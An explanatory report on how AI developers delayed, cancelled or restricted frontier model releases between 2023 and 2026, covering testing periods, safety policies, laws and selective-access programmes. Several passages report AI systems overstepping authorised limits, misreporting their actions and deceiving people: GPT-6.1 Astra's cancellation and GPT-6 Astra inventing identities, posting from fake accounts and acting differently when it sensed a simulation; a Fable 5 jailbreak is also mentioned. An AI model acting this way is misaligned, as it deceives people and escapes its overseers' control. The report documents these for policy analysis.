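OpenAI released ChatGPT three to four months after it finished training GPT-4, and ChatGPT gave rivals much of the encouragement that GPT-4 would have given them. So for companies that were mainly responding to public demand, the delay lasted about that long instead of seven months. Rivals had to wait until March 2023 only for lessons specific to GPT-4, such as how well a stronger model could do on professional exams. Any slowdown was therefore probably small.

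## How long models have been tested since GPT-4, and who can enforce a delay

No law made OpenAI wait before launching GPT-4. Two years later, OpenAI was reportedly giving some testers only days to test its models. In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic began holding models back again, and this time poor test results stopped a launch altogether. The companies made these decisions under their own rules, which they could change.

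### From six months to days

OpenAI launched GPT-4o, a model that handles speech and images as well as text, on 13 May 2024. In July, The Washington Post reported that the company had squeezed the final safety tests into about a week to meet the launch date. An insider quoted in Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)* said that OpenAI had sent out invitations to the launch party before its safety team ran the tests, and that "we basically failed at the process." OpenAI told the Post that it hadn't cut corners, but admitted that the launch had been stressful for its staff.

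The week covered only the last stage of testing. In a post eight days after the launch, OpenAI (2024) wrote that more than 70 outside experts had helped assess GPT-4o, and that it had used weaknesses in earlier checkpoints to design tests for later ones. According to the model's system card, the experts began work in early March. That gave them about ten weeks before the launch, but much less time with anything close to the final version. In the post, OpenAI also promised "additional time for safety testing before major launches".

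Less than a year later, the Financial Times reported the opposite. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* summarises the April 2025 article. People involved in testing o3, a new reasoning model, said they had only days, whereas GPT-4's testers had six months. They said the tests were less thorough and had too few resources. The sources said OpenAI wanted to release models faster to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. Windows Central reported that one person who knew about the o3 tests called the hurry "reckless".

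Another source gave a better reason for concern. Testers did not find some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities until two months into their work, so a one-week test would have missed them.

Comparing six months with a few days is still somewhat unfair to OpenAI. The six months included retraining GPT-4 as well as testing it, while the few days are how long some testers had access near the end. OpenAI also showed o3 publicly and invited safety researchers to apply for early access in December 2024, almost four months before launching it. However, the version it launched was not the one it had shown.

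| Model | Time before launch | Outside testers | Version they tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | About six months, including retraining | More than 50 experts, and ARC, which could connect the model to tools but not fine-tune it | Early versions; only OpenAI's staff tested the launch version |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | About ten weeks, with about one for the final tests | More than 70 experts | Successive checkpoints |
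| o3, April 2025 | Days for some testers | Several groups, including METR | Checkpoints that OpenAI called nearly identical to the final model |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Not published | The UK AI Security Institute, which ran simulated attacks | The institute published its results after the launch |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October 2026 | Not published | None named by OpenAI | OpenAI cancelled the launch |

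Testing times have gone up as well as down since GPT-4. In 2025, OpenAI gave METR several weeks with GPT-5, let it read the model's reasoning and answered questions about the model's training. Anthropic has also rushed testing, giving outside testers about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Some outsiders have gained much deeper access than GPT-4's testers had. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, names METR, SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators working inside Anthropic with "employee-like access". An evaluator who is there all year depends less on how many days the company allows to test a model before launch.

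### What automated tests can replace

In reply, OpenAI told the Financial Times that automation had made its tests faster. Johannes Heidecke, who led safety systems there, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

Automation does help with failures that are rare but easy to recognise. Suppose a model gives dangerous instructions in a fraction *p* of its answers to a certain kind of request. The chance of seeing at least one such answer in *n* independent attempts is

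1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each attempt has a one-in-a-thousand chance of revealing a problem, 100 attempts have about a 10% chance of revealing it and 3,000 attempts have about a 95% chance. A person making 50 requests a day would need 60 days to make 3,000 attempts, while software can make them overnight.

Automated tests can find a failure only if someone has already thought of the request that triggers it, however many times they are run. Automation can therefore speed up repeated tests far more than an open-ended search like the one GPT-4's outside experts carried out.

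Testing whether a model would help an amateur make a weapon can also take weeks, because researchers may have to recruit amateurs and watch them work. Testing what a malicious user could do with a retrained model requires retraining it first, and can require special datasets and outside experts. OpenAI had committed to such tests, but The Decoder reported that it had run them only on older, less capable models. The safety report for o3-mini, a small reasoning model, gave a result for a fine-tuned version of the older GPT-4o but none for fine-tuned versions of newer models.

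A former technical employee also criticised OpenAI for testing checkpoints and then releasing a later version. OpenAI answered that the checkpoints were almost identical to the final models. They may have been equally capable on standard tests, but behaviour can change during training, as Apollo Research found with o3. A short final round of tests on the version customers will get would be an easy precaution, especially with automation.

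### Safety policies and their exceptions

OpenAI and Anthropic published policies in 2023 that tied safeguards to what a model could do. Under the version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework in force since April 2025, a model with "High" capability in an area such as biology or hacking needs adequate safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development.

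Under the April 2025 version, OpenAI may also relax its own requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the overall risk has changed, announce the adjustment publicly and conclude that doing so won't meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. OpenAI published this version within a week of the Financial Times report.

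A sensible argument for the exception is that if anyone can already get dangerous help from a competitor's model, OpenAI's refusal protects few people and drives customers towards the less careful company. The public announcement also gives critics something to challenge. But OpenAI alone judges whether it has met these conditions, and exceptions like this one invite the competitive lowering of standards that Steven Adler described.

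Anthropic went further when it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) notes that Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause training if a model's abilities outgrew the company's means of controlling them. Anthropic reasoned that if one developer stopped to add safeguards while others carried on without strong ones, the world could end up less safe. The developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would no longer be able to do useful safety research.

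As in the earlier example of a six-month delay, this reasoning is strongest when rivals make progress independently, and much weaker for a company that is ahead and has some time to spare. Anthropic seems to have accepted this, since Time reported in February that the company still promised to delay development if it considered itself the leader and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant.

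By September Anthropic was arguably the leader. Karpf argued in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that the company was winning the race and shouldn't be trusted to police itself, even if its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was sincere. In a newsletter the same day, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf pointed out that Amodei had not been concerned enough to postpone the company's stock market flotation. Anthropic went public in November and raised $81 billion, according to Ortutay's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

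### OpenAI's slowdown and the cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra

In August 2026, OpenAI paused part of its AI development under its own policy. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited preliminary evidence that its forthcoming model Astra "may meet" the Critical threshold for hacking, at which the company's framework committed it to pausing development. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) stated more firmly that the company had determined Astra presented a Critical risk, and said this was the first time OpenAI had paused any part of its AI development over safety. OpenAI also cited the recent break-in at Hugging Face, though it said Astra had played no part in that.

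OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, in which software rewards a model for doing tasks well, for two weeks on models it intended to release. It used the time to strengthen its research systems and expand monitoring. OpenAI kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold for longer while it did smaller-scale training and tests, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that much of the other work involving Astra remained paused until it could meet a tougher security standard, and that OpenAI planned to rewrite its framework.

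OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September. Around then, Altman told staff that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals, according to Siddiqui (2026) in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. OpenAI was short of computing capacity and had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan. A slower pace may also have suited it for practical reasons, although the shortage would not explain why it strengthened its security.

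That month, OpenAI followed GPT-6 Astra with two more models, Sol and Luna, and planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October, according to Gangwar (2026) in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. The new version was supposed to be much better at working without human help.

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reported that it had done worse than its predecessor at staying within its authorised limits and at reporting what it had done. It was also more persistent, which is useful in an assistant except when it meets something it isn't allowed to do. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) said OpenAI had to balance persistence with staying within limits.

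OpenAI's decision to scrap Astra 6.1 is clearer evidence that testing can stop a launch than anything it published about GPT-4. The decision also had a visible downside. According to Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, OpenAI announced it the day before its annual developer conference, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic. But the damage was limited because OpenAI could keep building on the same base model and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

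Tests had not prevented similar problems in GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale. On the day OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, the UK AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. For example, it invented identities to deceive software developers and posted comments from fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews. As Jackson notes, the model often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, which makes its behaviour harder to interpret. The institute still found the attacks worrying, partly because the model sometimes attacked targets it had described as real.

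### Anthropic's three delays

In September, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies had to slow the improvement of their models so that work on preventing risks could keep up. On 30 November, he announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had taken three separate steps in response, which some news reports conflated.

It had paused the general release of new frontier models, those at or near the limits of current AI, because the classifiers it used to detect misuse were not good enough. It had also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and improved its monitoring. And it had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve alignment and protect its weights against theft.

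Anthropic kept its existing models on sale during the training delay. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company had released its two newest, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, on 9 November. Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the delay, and that it would last longer if the company wasn't satisfied with its progress by January.

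Anthropic also moved staff to safety and security. It had already transferred dozens of engineers from building models, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that it was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. These transfers may be better evidence of caution than the six weeks, because engineers working on safety and security can't easily make the company's next model stronger at the same time.

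Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% after the announcement. Investors evidently didn't expect the delay to harm the company much, and some may have found it reassuring. The rise makes it harder to treat the lost time as proof that the company made a sacrifice, though it doesn't mean the delay was insincere.

### What a postponed launch doesn't stop

Postponing a launch keeps a model away from criminals and careless customers, but the company's own staff may still be using it to write code, run experiments or train the next model. The Hugging Face break-in began in one of OpenAI's internal tests, so delaying a launch would not have prevented it.

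A withheld model can do harm by acting without permission on the company's own systems and reaching outside ones from there, or by speeding up research so that the next, more dangerous model arrives sooner. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, quotes Jain as saying that OpenAI wanted development to be safe both inside the company and after release. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* accordingly treated internal use as a separate stage, with its own alignment tests and close monitoring.

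| What the company postpones | What it holds back | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| General release | Misuse by the public | Internal use and training of the next model |
| Full internal use | Unauthorised actions on company systems, and some research | Testing, and use by a smaller group |
| Use of a new model in capabilities research | Help from that model in making its successors stronger | Research with older models |
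| Pretraining of the next model | The arrival of that model | Smaller experiments, and use of existing models |

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated how long such steps would delay dangerous capabilities. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that in the group's model, Anthropic's six-week training delay pushes back their arrival by a median of only two to three days, or about 5 to 7% of the six weeks. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

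The estimate is so small mainly because Anthropic is only postponing one training run. Its researchers can keep improving their methods in smaller experiments, and the run that starts in January will benefit from what they learn. Amodei acknowledged in a footnote that this would make up "some (but far from all) of the delay". The estimate is compatible with his statement because he was discussing the delay itself, while the AI Futures Project was forecasting when AI would become dangerous.

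Lifland expects more from another of Anthropic's measures. As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making models more capable. In the group's model, doing this throughout the period of fastest progress would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. The first figure makes intuitive sense, because researchers would always be working with AI assistance up to two weeks out of date. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

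These numbers are medians from very wide distributions, and they depend on the group's view that AI will soon do most AI research. The group also wants a far longer slowdown than Amodei does. But the comparison between a single six-week postponement and a wait that applies to every model does not depend on the exact numbers.

The training delay could still be worthwhile. Anthropic wanted the weeks to improve security and alignment, and more than 100 extra engineers might get a lot done in that time, even if dangerous abilities arrive almost as soon as they would have without the delay.

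### What state and EU laws require

American states have begun to turn company safety policies into legal duties. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment and say how far outside evaluators were involved. They must report serious safety incidents within 15 days.

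SB 53 partly covers models that nobody outside the company can use. A large developer's framework must address catastrophic risks from internal use, and the company must regularly send the state a summary of its assessments of those risks.

The state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, including a company's failure to follow its own framework. So a promise like the one Anthropic removed in February would now carry some legal weight while it remained in force. But a company can change its framework, even to shorten its testing, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

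New York's RAISE Act will take effect on 1 January 2027 and apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They will have 72 hours to report critical safety incidents, and fines for a first violation can reach $1 million, as The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The bill the legislature passed in 2025 would also have banned developers from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this ban.

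Illinois has a similar law, SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. An audit could reveal that a company had skipped tests it promised. But developers now release several models a year, so an annual audit may come too late to affect any particular launch.

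The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including through adversarial testing, and to reduce any serious risks they find. The European Commission gained the power to enforce these rules in August 2026. It can demand access to a model to evaluate it, and can require the developer to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. If a developer refuses any of these demands, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

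| Law | Main duties for developers of frontier models | Minimum testing period | Power to block or withdraw a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Publish and follow a framework; report on new models and incidents | None | None |
| New York, RAISE Act | Publish a framework; report incidents within 72 hours | None | None |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Publish a framework; from 2028, undergo yearly audits | None | None |
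| EU, AI Act | Evaluate models; reduce serious risks; report incidents | None in the Act; a voluntary code recommends 20 business days for most outside evaluations | The Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model |

Twenty business days is about four weeks, much more than some of o3's testers had. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the EU's code, but they can choose to comply with the Act in another way. The Commission has the power to recall a model, but developers don't need its approval before a launch. It can take an online service off the European market, but it can't recover copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. The Act also gives the Commission little control over a model that a company uses only in-house and never offers in Europe.

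The US federal government has no comparable law, but it can pressure companies. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that the government asked OpenAI in June 2026 to stagger the release of GPT-5.6. When OpenAI slowed work on Astra that August, a White House official said the company had informed the administration voluntarily.

Jackson thought OpenAI was right to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra but should not have been the one to decide. Having the best model on the market is worth a lot of money, and even if OpenAI kept behaving sensibly, a rival might use the delay to get ahead. A reader replied that only OpenAI could decide not to release the model, since OpenAI had made it. That is a fair description of American law at the time, but it doesn't address Jackson's worry about the next company to face the choice.

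### Amodei's proposals

In his November essay, Amodei suggested five principles for a federal law. Companies would have to assess the risks of each new frontier model when they began training it or using it internally. Government agencies, or organisations they licensed, would test models. Evaluators with access similar to an employee's would work inside every frontier company. The fourth was a waiting period, at first perhaps 60 to 90 days, before a company could use a much more capable model to improve later ones, and an agency could extend that period.

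The fifth was to control the overall pace of development. According to Johnson, Amodei thought the government could do this by limiting the computing power that companies use for AI research, or by stopping them from training or deploying models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Amodei was open to both but preferred the second, because it would reward companies for making safer technology.

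Under these proposals, the government could block commercial releases, internal use and training when the risk to the public was unacceptable. Amodei wanted a clear administrative procedure to prevent secretive or arbitrary decisions. Lifland supported the power but expected bitter disagreements over how to use it, because nobody has a reliable way to measure these risks yet. The AI Futures Project preferred a limit on computing power, which regulators could measure more easily.

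*Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on the day it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be safety cases, which are organised arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. OpenAI conceded that an AI safety case would be hard to make as rigorous as those used in aviation and nuclear power, since each more capable model may behave in new ways.

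Axios reported in December that David Sacks had called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". He had earlier said the same of Anthropic's warnings about open models. The suspicion isn't unreasonable, because a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can afford embedded evaluators and long risk assessments more easily than a new competitor can, and Anthropic would help define what counted as good practice.

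However, some details of the plan count against this explanation. Companies seeking favourable rules usually want one national standard that overrides state laws, and protection from lawsuits if they comply. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei rejecting both. Amodei says states should be free to go further in most areas, and complying with the law should not shield a company from liability. A waiting period for much more capable models would also first delay whichever company had the strongest model, which in late 2026 could well have been Anthropic. Congress could reduce the remaining danger by exempting small developers and letting an independent agency set the standards.

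Karpf had objected in September that monitors like METR have little force without government penalties behind them, unlike the bank regulators Amodei had compared them to. The November proposals partly meet this objection because they would give the government power to act on what evaluators found. Until Congress passes such a law, Anthropic's evaluators can criticise a model but can't stop the company from using it.

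Amodei continued to reject a complete pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he feared that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. Lifland disagreed. The AI Futures Project wanted the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate a slowdown with China. If negotiations failed, it wanted the United States to resume development as slowly as possible without losing its lead.

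### Can competitors agree to wait?

A joint delay would solve the problem that Anthropic described in February, because careful companies would not fall behind careless ones. But American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to hold back new products could easily count as one.

On 18 September 2026, subscribers to AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They argued that the companies' leaders had in effect made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown, according to the Associated Press. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety. Altman had said that safety work didn't need to wait for one.

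The subscribers have to show that the companies made an agreement. Each company may lawfully delay its own model, even if it expects others to do the same. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that similar behaviour by competitors isn't enough to support such a case unless the facts also suggest an agreement. The evidence available by December fits separate decisions better than an agreement. OpenAI cancelled one model because of its own test results, Anthropic postponed a different stage of development two months later, and Google released several models that autumn.

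If the companies did make an agreement, good intentions might not be a legal defence. The Supreme Court rejected a similar defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The engineers' society had barred its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The court ruled that competitors could not justify restricting competition by claiming that competition itself was dangerous.

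Companies have more freedom to ask the government for help. The law generally protects joint lobbying, even for rules that would restrict competition, so Altman and Amodei can both support a mandatory waiting period. If Congress enacted one, companies would have to obey it and wouldn't need promises from each other. Congress could also exempt safety agreements from antitrust law, though most of the experts who answered a US Chamber of Commerce question in November opposed a formal exemption. They preferred guidance from regulators on what companies may discuss, which would make it safer to share test results but probably wouldn't let companies agree on a launch date.

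## Models offered only to approved customers in 2026

A company with a finished model can also sell it to a few customers before releasing it to everyone, as OpenAI did with GPT-3. OpenAI had stopped vetting ordinary API customers by the end of 2022. In April 2026, Anthropic revived the practice with Mythos, which it considered too good at hacking for general release, and OpenAI and Google soon did something similar. From June, the US government also helped decide who could use the newest models, and one of its orders led Anthropic to take two of them offline.

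### Mythos and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but offered it only to organisations that would use it to protect software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the model as better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting security flaws. In a few weeks, the model had found thousands of flaws that the software's developers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic expected other AI developers to have models this good soon, and some to be less careful about who used them. It wanted the people responsible for important software to fix the flaws first.

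The first partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic admitted more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It offered participants up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to groups that secure open-source software.

VibeCodeHQ's *Anthropic Just Launched Project Glasswing With Claude Mythos* reports that Anthropic had not trained Mythos specifically for security work. The company attributed the model's hacking ability to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. Withholding Mythos therefore also kept Anthropic's best programming assistant from people with no interest in hacking. Willison thought the flaws might justify a huge investment in repairs, but called the lack of general access bad news for anyone who wasn't a trusted partner.

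On 30 April, OpenAI restricted its security model GPT-5.4-Cyber to defenders it had verified. AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, quoted a TechCrunch headline that said OpenAI had earlier disparaged Anthropic for limiting access to Mythos.

Anthropic opened Glasswing to 150 more organisations on 2 June, bringing the total to about 200. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026), they included power, water, healthcare and communications companies. The Financial Times reported that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency had also received access.

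### The executive order of 2 June

President Trump signed an executive order on AI and security the same day. He had planned to sign a broader version on 21 May but postponed it, reportedly after calls from David Sacks and technology executives (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*).

The final order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave federal agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for testing models before release. The director of the National Security Agency would use classified tests to decide which models were good enough at hacking to fall under the framework. A developer could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who would get it next.

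In the order, the period of up to 30 days comes before a model's release to trusted partners, although news reports often described it as a review before public release. The public could therefore wait longer than 30 days, and the order sets no limit on how long the trusted partners' stage lasts. For example, if a developer gave officials a model on 1 March and they took the full 30 days, trusted partners could start using it on 31 March. If they had it to themselves for two weeks, the public would get it in mid-April.

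The order also states that its section on frontier models doesn't authorise mandatory licensing. This doesn't restrict the government's powers under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the two models were the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had much stronger safeguards. The most important were classifiers that blocked requests for help with hacking. Anthropic set them to block many harmless requests too, so that a user who got slightly past them would still be some way from getting dangerous help.

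At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a government letter telling it to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model, inside or outside the United States. The company couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, as its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced that day. Its other models stayed available. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), a US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter.

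The letter imposed an export control, a restriction on giving foreigners sensitive goods or technology. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig called the letter an escalation in the government's use of such controls on advanced AI.

The directive worked within hours because Anthropic had kept the weights and officials needed to write to only one company. A developer that controls access to its model can be forced to cut off every customer.

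Accounts differ on what alarmed the government. The Next Web's *Anthropic spent six months warning the world about AI* pointed to a jailbreak posted on X on 10 June. Anthropic later attributed the directive to a report by researchers at Amazon, its main cloud computing backer. They had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic's account is more likely to be right, because by then it had reviewed the report with both Amazon and the government.

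The government relaxed the restriction in stages. On 26 June, the Commerce Department cleared Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners" in a letter that didn't mention Fable 5 (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic first restored Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, after 19 days offline.

Anthropic had by then trained a new classifier that blocked the method in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, though it also interrupted more harmless programming work. The company promised the government earlier access to major new models and their safeguards, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reported that the department dropped its licence requirement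 after Anthropic agreed to security commitments.

### GPT-5.6 Sol

On 26 June, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 Sol and two cheaper models to a small group of partners only. ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026) reported that there were roughly 20 approved customers, none of whom OpenAI had named. Stan reported that the request to limit access came out of talks with the White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology. Sam Altman had told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer".

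OpenAI complied but objected publicly, writing in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that this kind of process shouldn't become the "long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users, businesses, defenders and partners abroad. The company accepted a short preview as the best way to reach a general release within weeks.

OpenAI rated Sol below its Critical threshold for hacking. In tests on two web browsers, Sol found flaws and some building blocks of an attack but didn't complete a working attack by itself. OpenAI had used more than 700,000 hours of chip time, equal to running 1,000 chips for about a month, on automated searches for jailbreaks that would work across many kinds of request. During the preview, it also wanted to find out whether its safeguards interfered with legitimate work.

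The preview lasted 13 days. CAISI ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer officials' questions. On 7 July, OpenAI announced that the models would launch two days later, and Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public* reported that the company was expanding the preview globally in the meantime. OpenAI released the models to the public on 9 July, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

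When Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that OpenAI had received government approval, a White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted". A week earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had written that his department worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The two statements are legally compatible, since the export control on Anthropic's models was binding and the request to OpenAI was not. However, OpenAI had just seen the government force Anthropic's models off the market, so it had good reason to treat the request as more than a suggestion.

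### Gemini 4 Carbon

Google first tried selective access with Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, a specialised model that finds and repairs software flaws. On 21 July, Google DeepMind (2026) announced that it would offer the model only to governments and trusted partners, to give defenders a head start. TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* (2026) noted that Google hadn't published its criteria for choosing who gets access.

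Google later did the same with its strongest general model. It announced Gemini 4 Carbon on 28 October and gave it first to some of the defenders in its Fairwind Program. TrustList's *Gemini 4 Carbon* reports that Google was also taking part in the government's voluntary testing and promised everyone else access "as soon as possible", without naming a date. Google opened the model to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers on 10 November (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*). Consumers needed a subscription that starts at $100 a month (Keverenge, 2026, *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Carbon to AI Ultra subscribers*).

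The Fairwind Program has more than 650 partners, according to Google's *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*. Partners may give access only to their own security teams and must protect their accounts with measures such as multi-factor authentication.

### Access tiers for security professionals

Anthropic has since made Mythos available to more people without letting most of them give it instructions directly. Business customers have been able to have Mythos 5 scan their own code since August 2026, through a product called Claude Security. They receive a list of flaws and suggested repairs, and a person must approve each repair. Anthropic argues in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that this is much less risky than direct access, because a user who receives only repairs cannot ask for an attack.

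Security professionals who need direct access can apply to the Cyber Verification Program, which weakens the safeguards for approved users. Anthropic divided it into three tiers on 6 October and moved existing Glasswing members to the highest one. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out the rules:

| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | User limit | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
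| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, checking flaws | Organisations and individuals | None by default | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised test attacks and the tools for them | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Test attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

Individuals must show government-issued photo identification. Companies applying for Red Team Access also need evidence such as professional certificates, accreditation or past test reports, and must carry out background checks. Anthropic reviews every Specialized Access application together with the US government. It bans some activities in all tiers, including extortion and election interference. It also retains most participants' data to look for misuse.

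Approval can be quick for a qualified researcher. AppSec Santa described a case under the programme's earlier, single-tier version in which Claude blocked a researcher's work in the morning and Anthropic approved the researcher that afternoon.

### Comparison with GPT-3

| Model | Who decided | What they reviewed | Danger they feared | How long it lasted | Why it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
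| GPT-3, 2020 | OpenAI | Each planned application | Spam, abuse and disinformation | 17 months for the waiting list; 28 for approval before launch | OpenAI trusted its monitoring more, and customers wanted less friction |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Anthropic | The customer | Attacks on important software | No general release planned | Anthropic released a later model with safeguards |
| Fable 5, June 2026 | Commerce Department | The model's safeguards | Users getting past the safeguards | 19 days | A new classifier and promises to the government |
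| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | OpenAI and the administration | The customer and the model | Hacking | 13 days | More government tests and meetings |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, October 2026 | Google | The customer | Hacking | 13 days | Google had planned to widen access gradually |

OpenAI's production review of GPT-3 focused on what a developer wanted to build, while the 2026 programmes pay more attention to who the customer is. The change makes sense because a propagandist needs GPT-3 to produce a lot of text, but an attacker may need only one good answer from a 2026 model about a flaw in widely used software. An honest tester might ask the same question, and the customer's identity is one of the few things that can distinguish the two.

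Anthropic still asks about the product when an approved company wants to serve its own customers with the model. It accepts products whose users can't direct the model or see its unedited output, but not yet products that let users write their own instructions. OpenAI's reviewers had preferred limited applications of GPT-3 for much the same reason. Anthropic also asks for evidence it can check independently, whereas OpenAI relied heavily on applicants' descriptions and videos.

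The restrictions involving the government lasted far less time than GPT-3's, but they kept finished products from people who could otherwise have used them immediately. They also had a more specific purpose. CAISI could test whether a jailbreak still worked on Fable 5, while OpenAI relaxed its controls on GPT-3 without publishing before-and-after figures on misuse. But developers who wanted to use GPT-3 could read the five questions OpenAI's reviewers would consider, whereas OpenAI and the government were still working out the rules for GPT-5.6 during the preview.

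### How much time defenders gained

Anthropic intended selective access to give defenders time, and a few of the fixes are public. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD and another in the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had missed five million times. It also found a way for an ordinary user to take complete control of a computer running Linux. Developers had fixed all of these by the time Anthropic announced the programme.

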